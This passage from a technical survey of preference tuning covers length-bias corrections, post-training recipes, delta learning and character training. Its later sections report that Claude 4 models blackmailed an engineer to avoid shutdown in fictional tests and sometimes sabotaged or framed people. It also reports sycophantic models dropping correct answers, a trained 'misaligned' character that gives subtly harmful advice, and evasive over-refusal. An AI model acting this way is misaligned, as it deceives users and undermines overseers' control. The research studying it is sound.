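The sign is correct for a penalty, even though a longer preferred answer lowers the loss. In that case, length already accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.01, a preferred answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one gives an initial update weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50, and one 50 tokens shorter gives 0.62.

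At the same β, R-DPO produced much shorter answers than ordinary DPO, with no significant change in win rate. When Park and colleagues compared runs with answers of equal length, R-DPO's win rate was higher by almost 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit summaries. This comparison is less clean because the DPO runs needed a much higher β to keep their answers short, so they learned less from the data.

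Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the earlier example, both answers gained 0.02 per token, so the normalised margin is zero. SimPO uses a similar average without a reference model, and Raheja and Pochhi describe this as a way to address verbosity. Length normalisation removes the bias that comes from summing, but annotators' preference for long answers remains. It also introduces the imbalance found in GRPO, since each token of a rejected answer with 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight it would get in an answer with 100.

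*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a related method that changes how the loss calculates an answer's likelihood so that extra length counts for less. The paper reports better performance and answers 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods.

Ferrara and colleagues' bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) estimates the annotators' bias during training instead of fixing a penalty in advance. The developer names an attribute, such as having at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. The loss adds a learned number to the margin when the preferred answer has the attribute and subtracts it when the rejected answer does. On MultiPref, this number settled at about 0.8 for the smaller model. With that value, a pair's initial weight is 0.31 if the long answer won and 0.69 if the short answer won.

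The table compares the methods on MultiPref. The gap is the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs with a large difference in length minus its accuracy on other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the policy has learned the annotators' preference for longer responses.

| Method | Tokens (0.5B) | Gap (0.5B) | Tokens (8B) | Gap (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
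| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

R-DPO cut the most tokens. Ferrara and colleagues argue that it overcorrected, because its negative gap indicates a preference for the shorter answer. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in length and left a gap close to zero. Ferrara and colleagues could not tell whether BA-DPO's answers were better or worse than DPO's, because their AI judge's scores rose with length.

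It isn't clear that half is the right amount to remove, and preference labels can't be used to determine it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels are equally consistent with length having real value and with all annotators sharing a bias towards it. Raising the assumed value of length and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Developers therefore have to decide how much length they want. By default, BA-DPO stays close to the reference model's behaviour, which also preserves any bias that model already had.

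BA-DPO's accuracy is easier to judge when the bias is known, so Ferrara and colleagues signed answers with first names and simulated annotators who favoured some groups of names. DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from about 50% to 96%. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of such shifts, depending on the model and the group of names.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers who use a separate reward model can start by balancing its training data by length. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than those of the SFT model. The judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. But on RLCD the correlation hardly changed, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close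 to guessing. Balancing the data may work only when the labels also contain other signals that are easy to learn.

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs that share the same network. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other to be independent of it. The developer then discards the first output and uses only the second for reinforcement learning. The paper reports that this almost eliminates the reward's correlation with length and produces a better policy.

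A reward model's scores can depend on length even when their linear correlation with length is zero. This can happen if scores are highest for answers of medium length and fall off equally on both sides. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) address this in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They use a second network, trained to predict the difference in length between two answers from the reward model's internal representation of them. They train the reward model to make this prediction fail, which also removes nonlinear relationships. They report better results than earlier corrections for length, formatting and sycophancy.

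A developer can also adjust the scores of a finished reward model. One published method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on five reward models. With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

But rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, and both best-of-N sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four leading reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on AlpacaEval after the correction, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On the maths problems in GSM8K, all five tended to score longer answers higher. When the corrected models chose among several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy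 on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in one.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the model became much less accurate as it shifted from long answers to overconfident ones. The strongest length penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, while accuracy on the factual test TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41% and average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

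Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour a confident tone. This explanation is uncertain, because shorter answers might also leave out text that helps the model recall a fact.

Penalising length could also make a model more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. But the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment, so this correlation doesn't mean that penalising length will always increase sycophancy.

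Ferrara and colleagues found that R-DPO can shorten answers while increasing their use of Markdown. When they trained the half-billion-parameter model with R-DPO at its published strength of α = 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% after SFT. At that strength, a pair in which the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer has an initial weight of 0.02, while a pair in which it is 200 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer won. With α = 0.005, Markdown use was about the same as under DPO.

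BA-DPO can correct for several attributes at once, but only those the developer has named. In the experiment with signatures, the simulated annotators had two biases, one linked to gender and one to race. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in the policy.

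## Where preference tuning sits in published training recipes

Developers usually apply several of these methods in sequence before releasing a model. Some publish the whole sequence, and a few have also tested the effect of leaving out a stage.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, according to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In each round, Meta first trained a reward model. The best current model then generated answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30 according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Meta used the reward model to pick one. Meta used the selected answers for SFT, ran DPO on preference pairs, and started the next round with the improved model. It used the reward model only to filter the SFT data and did no online reinforcement learning.

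The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3 in three stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 354,192 preference pairs. Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO over PPO because it made experiments simpler and cheaper. The DPO stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. Its MATH score rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 32.8.

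Ai2 used a similar recipe for its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that the 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model in its final stage, because Ai2 had switched to GRPO.

### DeepSeek-R1 and SmolLM3

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main part of its recipe for R1, which has four stages:

1. SFT on examples of readable, conversational reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions thousands of examples, while Lambert gives a figure of more than 100,000.
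2. GRPO on reasoning problems, with rewards from rules and checking programs only.
3. Another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, including the best answers from the previous stage. About three quarters were reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
4. A second round of GRPO, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Preference learning was a brief final step in R1's training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) argues that DeepSeek could use learned rewards at this point only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

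Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model with much less compute and no reinforcement learning. After SFT on 1.8 billion tokens, Hugging Face ran one round of anchored preference optimisation (APO), which had done better than DPO in its internal tests. APO improved the model's mathematics, coding and chat, among other skills, but Hugging Face gives no figures for the gains.

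The tuned model had become worse at handling long texts. Hugging Face attributed this mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, but the APO data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. Averaging the weights of the tuned model (90%) and an earlier checkpoint (10%) restored its performance on long texts.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) has the most informative tests of separate stages. Ai2 released two kinds of model, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The Think recipe used about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter version with and without the DPO stage:

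| Stages | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO still added 2.2 points when reinforcement learning followed it, so the two stages don't teach exactly the same things. These results come from single runs, however, and DPO didn't help with everything. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 82.3 after reinforcement learning.

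The stages of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show a clearer division of labour:

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

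All of the improvement in chat came from DPO, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. In competition mathematics, reinforcement learning produced more than twice as much improvement as DPO.

Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped rising at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 kept rising past that point. Ai2 therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

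Ai2 also removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This shortened the Instruct model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but it led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Ai2 guesses that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it is allowed to write during that stage.

### Pairs from a pool of models

Most preference pairs in these recipes come from language models. For Tülu 3, for example, Ai2 had a pool of models answer each prompt, including the SFT model it was about to train. GPT-4o scored the answers for about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Lambert explains that including the model's own answers makes DPO adjust the probabilities of text that the model writes.

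Using better models to generate answers does not always improve preference data. When Ai2 updated this method for Olmo 3 with newer models and a stronger judge, the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 using the old OLMo 2 data. This was probably because every model in the new pool was good, so the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. Including weak models in every comparison raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4.

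### Delta learning

The other method needs no judge because a stronger model writes every preferred answer and a weaker model from the same family writes every rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference in quality between the two answers, or delta, can improve a model even if both are worse than what it already writes.

Their simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. But DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to add more headings, and did so until nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to 5.9. The experiment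 also shows that DPO can greatly amplify a trivial difference between paired answers.

The same contrast appears in mathematics. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that Tülu 3's SFT model solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems. Further SFT on answers from a slightly weaker 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered this to 46.4%. Using DPO instead, with those answers as chosen and a 1-billion-parameter model's answers as rejected, raised it to 81.5%.

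Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs of answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, labelling the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The model trained on these pairs averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the one trained on the original data. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, so model size was a fair substitute for a judge.

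Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a vector, and its skill is the cosine of its angle to the correct vector. Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.8 and its two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one takes the student along the difference between their vectors, which has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, even though both teachers are too weak to be worth imitating. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are nearly unrelated to the student's own errors and seldom make them worse, provided that training stops in time.

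Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In these pairs, both answers were much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training, so DPO may have suppressed good behaviour.

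It isn't clear which differences between preferred and rejected answers matter when tuning a model for reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics. Using a stronger model to write the preferred answers improved science and coding scores but barely changed mathematics scores. The correctness of the final answers also had little effect. All four combinations of right and wrong answers raised the mathematics average from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including reversed pairs, where the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. But the gains from reversed pairs could also mean that part of the improvement comes from DPO training in general and not from the intended difference between the answers.

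SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both used delta-learning pairs, with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. When Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 Think model on the 32-billion-parameter model's answers with SFT, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. For the Instruct model, Ai2 compared both ways of making pairs:

| Preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
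| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs, with weak models included | 57.4 |
| Delta-learning pairs | 57.6 |
| Both | 60.4 |

Combining them worked best, but about 70% of the improvement over delta learning alone came from a single test, BigBenchHard.

### Stylistic shortcuts

Two models differ in style as well as quality, and with a fixed pair of models the stylistic differences always point the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one stylistic feature predicts the label:

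accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p − q|

Here p and q are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that figure. In a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points isn't always the one whose answer is preferred, so bullet points predict the preference less reliably.

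Curci and colleagues tested this on six chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All six improved on average when trained on judged data from a pool. When trained on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B to the same prompts, three got worse and the others gained much less or nothing. OLMo 2 1B, for which Ai2 had designed the prompts, gained 4.8 points from the pool and lost 0.1 on average across several fixed pairs. The implicit reward's accuracy on the training pairs was about 27% higher with fixed pairs, as expected if the policy was learning an easy cue.

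Length was one such cue. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen pairs, compared with 55% of the pairs in the pool. Pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such difference but still gave poor results. For one of these pairs, a classifier given only formatting features scored a preferred answer higher than a rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair of models it did so every time.

Drawing answers from nine models without a judge produced better results than fixed pairs for three of four policies, but all stayed well below the policies trained on judged data. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences themselves. Their results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The studies used different students and generators,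 and nobody has shown which difference explains the conflict. For now, Ai2's mixture of both kinds of pairs looks safer than fixed pairs alone.

Fixed pairs can also pass on behaviour that doesn't appear in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then had a simulated user object. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

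The DPO dataset contains no examples of a model giving in like this. But of the two models that generated its responses, Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy apparently learned this difference along with the others. Across 15 pairings of generating models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, so developers can't easily filter the problem out, but they can test both generating models for unwanted habits before using them.

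### Many specialists, one final model

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which merges specialist models into one. Several other developers have since adopted the method. After a shared SFT stage, Xiaomi trained a teacher for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with rewards suited to that domain. A single student then learned from all the teachers.

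The student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that domain computes the probability it would have given each token. In one form of the method, a token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. The student gets separate feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer one score.

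*MOPD* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter student matched or exceeded its teachers on most benchmarks. But the teachers need to resemble the student. In a smaller experiment, replacing the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable. In one version, training collapsed and two scores fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1.

Other developers have varied the method:

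- DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and compares teacher and student over the entire vocabulary.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers for a 250-billion-parameter model. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation they need.
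- *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and compares only each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest grouped together.
- MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the outcome, so that the student can surpass its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that one of its teachers is a frozen copy of the student, which limits drift much as the reference model does in RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

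Training the specialists takes a lot of reinforcement learning. In his November 2026 lecture, Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

Much of this compute goes into generating answers. In training Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ai2 used about five times as much compute for generating answers as for updating the model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter version. Attempts at agent tasks take longer than attempts at simpler ones. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering. Lambert warns that complete recipes of this kind are becoming too expensive for most researchers outside the largest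 companies.

### DPO and reward models in 2026

Developers still use reward models and AI judges for requests whose answers a program can't check, as in the RLHF stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from 2026. Ai2 used Qwen3-32B to score Olmo 3's chat answers from 0 to 1 during reinforcement learning. The scoring also kept chat quality from falling when the model trained on precise instructions.

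DPO's role in the newest large models is less certain. Curci and colleagues say that DPO has a low cost, works without verifiable answers, and gives reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone. They cite Olmo 3, from December 2025, as evidence for the last point. The published outline of MiMo-V2.5's training includes SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, but not DPO. Lambert says that developers train the specialist models with "older-style" recipes, which could include DPO.

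The leading developers of closed models publish little about their methods. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but outsiders can't check the details. It also isn't publicly known how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still rely on DPO.

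## Shaping character, refusals and honesty

Developers also use preference tuning to shape how a model behaves, for example whether it flatters people and when it refuses a request. They write the desired behaviour as a principle, generate pairs of answers in which one follows the principle and the other breaks it, and label the one that follows it as preferred. They then train the model on these pairs and test it on prompts of a different kind.

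### From a principle to preference pairs

A developer who wants a model to disagree politely when a user gets a fact wrong might write the principle "Correct the user's false claims courteously and confirm true ones." One prompt could be "I know Sydney is Australia's capital. When did it get that status?" In the preferred answer, the model explains that the capital is Canberra and that many people make the same mistake. In the rejected answer, it accepts the premise and invents a date. A language model can write both answers, the first with the principle in its instructions and the second with an instruction to agree with the user. The developer deletes these instructions before training so that the policy learns to follow the principle without seeing it.

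The data also need prompts in which the user is right. If the user is always wrong, every preferred answer disagrees and every rejected one agrees, so the policy can fit the labels perfectly by always disagreeing. If the user is right half the time, disagreement is equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. The answers in each pair should also be similar in length and tone, or the policy may learn those differences instead.

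*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a useful control for such experiments. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B were trained with DPO on pairs made from trivia questions, in which the preferred answer disagreed with a user's wrong opinion. A second version of each model was trained on the same prompts with the preference labels shuffled at random. Any change that appears in both versions comes from DPO training in general, not from the preference for disagreement.

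*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a multiple-choice question and adds a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option. It then trains the model to answer the altered question as it answered the original. Because the targets are the model's own answers, nobody has to write them, and the training doesn't pull the model towards the habits of an older, weaker one. The paper tests models on MMLU exam questions, with a user's suggestion to measure sycophancy and without one to measure ability.

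Held-out trivia questions would mostly show that the model has learned the training task. A harder test uses a different situation, such as a user objecting to a correct answer, or describing a quarrel and asking who was at fault.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used written principles in place of human labels. The team started with a model trained only to be helpful and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, critiqued each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and then rewrote the answer. The team repeated the critique and rewriting four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

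The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a reward model. The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF.

The labels were the judge's probabilities for the two options. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 98% corresponds to a reward gap of 3.9 and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.4, so the limit prevents extreme scores.

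The project also aimed to undo the evasiveness that human labels had encouraged. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model trained on their choices often refused to discuss controversial questions. Once it had refused, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new model was almost never evasive and explained its objections instead. Crowdworkers rated it less harmful than the model trained on human labels, but they had been told for this test to prefer answers that weren't evasive, which favoured the new model.

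Too much training made the model overly harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and judged from reading samples that this helped.

### Open Character Training

Companies have published few details of how they train a model's character. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released a complete open method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 11 characters. Most of the characters were styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three concerned values: "loving", "flourishing" (candid and concerned for humanity) and "misaligned" (giving subtly harmful advice).

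The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. One statement for the humorous character is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. The loss includes an SFT term and an extra KL penalty.
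3. The tuned model writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts completes the training.

The last step is meant to add details that the constitution leaves out. For example, the nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

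Asking a model to describe its personality is an unreliable test, so Maiya and colleagues examined its choices. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and to answer without naming its choice. A judge then guessed the trait from the answer. From 25,000 choices, they calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits. Training raised the ratings of the desired traits and lowered those of opposite traits that the constitutions hadn't mentioned. After training for the loving character, the three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.87, up from 0.44. Some of this convergence may come from their shared teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote all the preferred answers.

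The researchers also tried to make the models drop their characters by adding instructions, such as a request to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the answer. Models given the constitution only as a prompt often returned to the usual assistant style. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, preserved the characters well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full method was the most robust on average.

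In another test, the original model wrote the first answer, the user replied "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second answer. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score for recognising the character in the second answer, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from another method.

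| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The self-written texts clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the introspection or just from the extra training on in-character text. The coherence results also depend on GLM 4.5 Air, which was both teacher and judge, and no human raters checked them.

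Maiya and colleagues tested the three value-related characters on five standard benchmarks and report notable losses only for the misaligned one. Llama's MMLU score, for example, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% with that character, perhaps because its constitution encourages misleading answers. In their results, however, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and to 47.4% with the loving one. These drops are several times the standard error, and they matter because both characters are meant to be candid and caring.

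### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic says it used its earlier constitution for Claude in the same two ways as its 2022 principles, for self-critique and for AI feedback. It added character training in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this process used only data generated by Claude but relied on researchers to check closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

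Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates documents that teach the constitution's content, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings can serve as preference data, but Anthropic doesn't specify which algorithm uses them or how much they contribute. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

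*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly explains reasons, whereas the old text listed rules. It states that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's character. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to protect itself at the user's expense. Open Character Training also found changes in unmentioned traits, which fits this view.

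Anthropic has tested the approach on a specific problem. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
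|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so the test scenarios differ in kind from the training prompts. To make the data, the team split the constitution into sections, generated dilemmas for each, and had Claude rewrite every answer to match the relevant section. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test result but not the scores on a broader automated audit, whereas the advice data improved both.

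These experiments used SFT, so they are better evidence about how to write the data than about preference losses. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also found that improvements from training on documents about the constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

### Which training stage makes models sycophantic?

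*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, where 50% is neutral. The advice test checks for responses that validate users, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

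| Test | Model | Pretrained | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
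| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every score was already at least 92% of what it would reach after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3, the model in which Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate of giving in by 20 points. Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test also shows an increase, but of only 3.3 points. Their simulated users may have raised the rate less because they applied more pressure from the start. Blank and colleagues' users objected in a sentence or two, while Yang and colleagues' went on to give arguments and citations, and the SFT model already gave in to them 60% of the time. SmolLM3's scores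 fell or stayed the same, although some of its preference pairs came from the same two Qwen models as Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. The rest came from Tülu 3's preference data, which may explain why the two models' results differed.

Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3's SFT model with KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two anchored losses, and each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much. The source of the preference pairs mattered more than the loss. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which used judged answers from a pool of models, slightly lowered sycophancy, but retraining with delta-learning pairs more than doubled it.

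The number of training examples is a poor guide to their influence, because the same preferred answers had a much larger effect when training contrasted them with rejected ones. This complicates another of Yang and colleagues' arguments, that SFT gives a model more exposure to sycophancy than preference tuning does. They base it on SFT using 7 to 43 times as many examples, while the two kinds of data were about equally sycophantic on average by a measure based on the models' internal activations.

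Reinforcement learning can also change sycophancy. Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in its final reinforcement-learning stage. Besides checking answers with programs, which can't check opinions, Ai2 used an AI judge to score chat answers in this stage, and the judge may have rewarded agreement.

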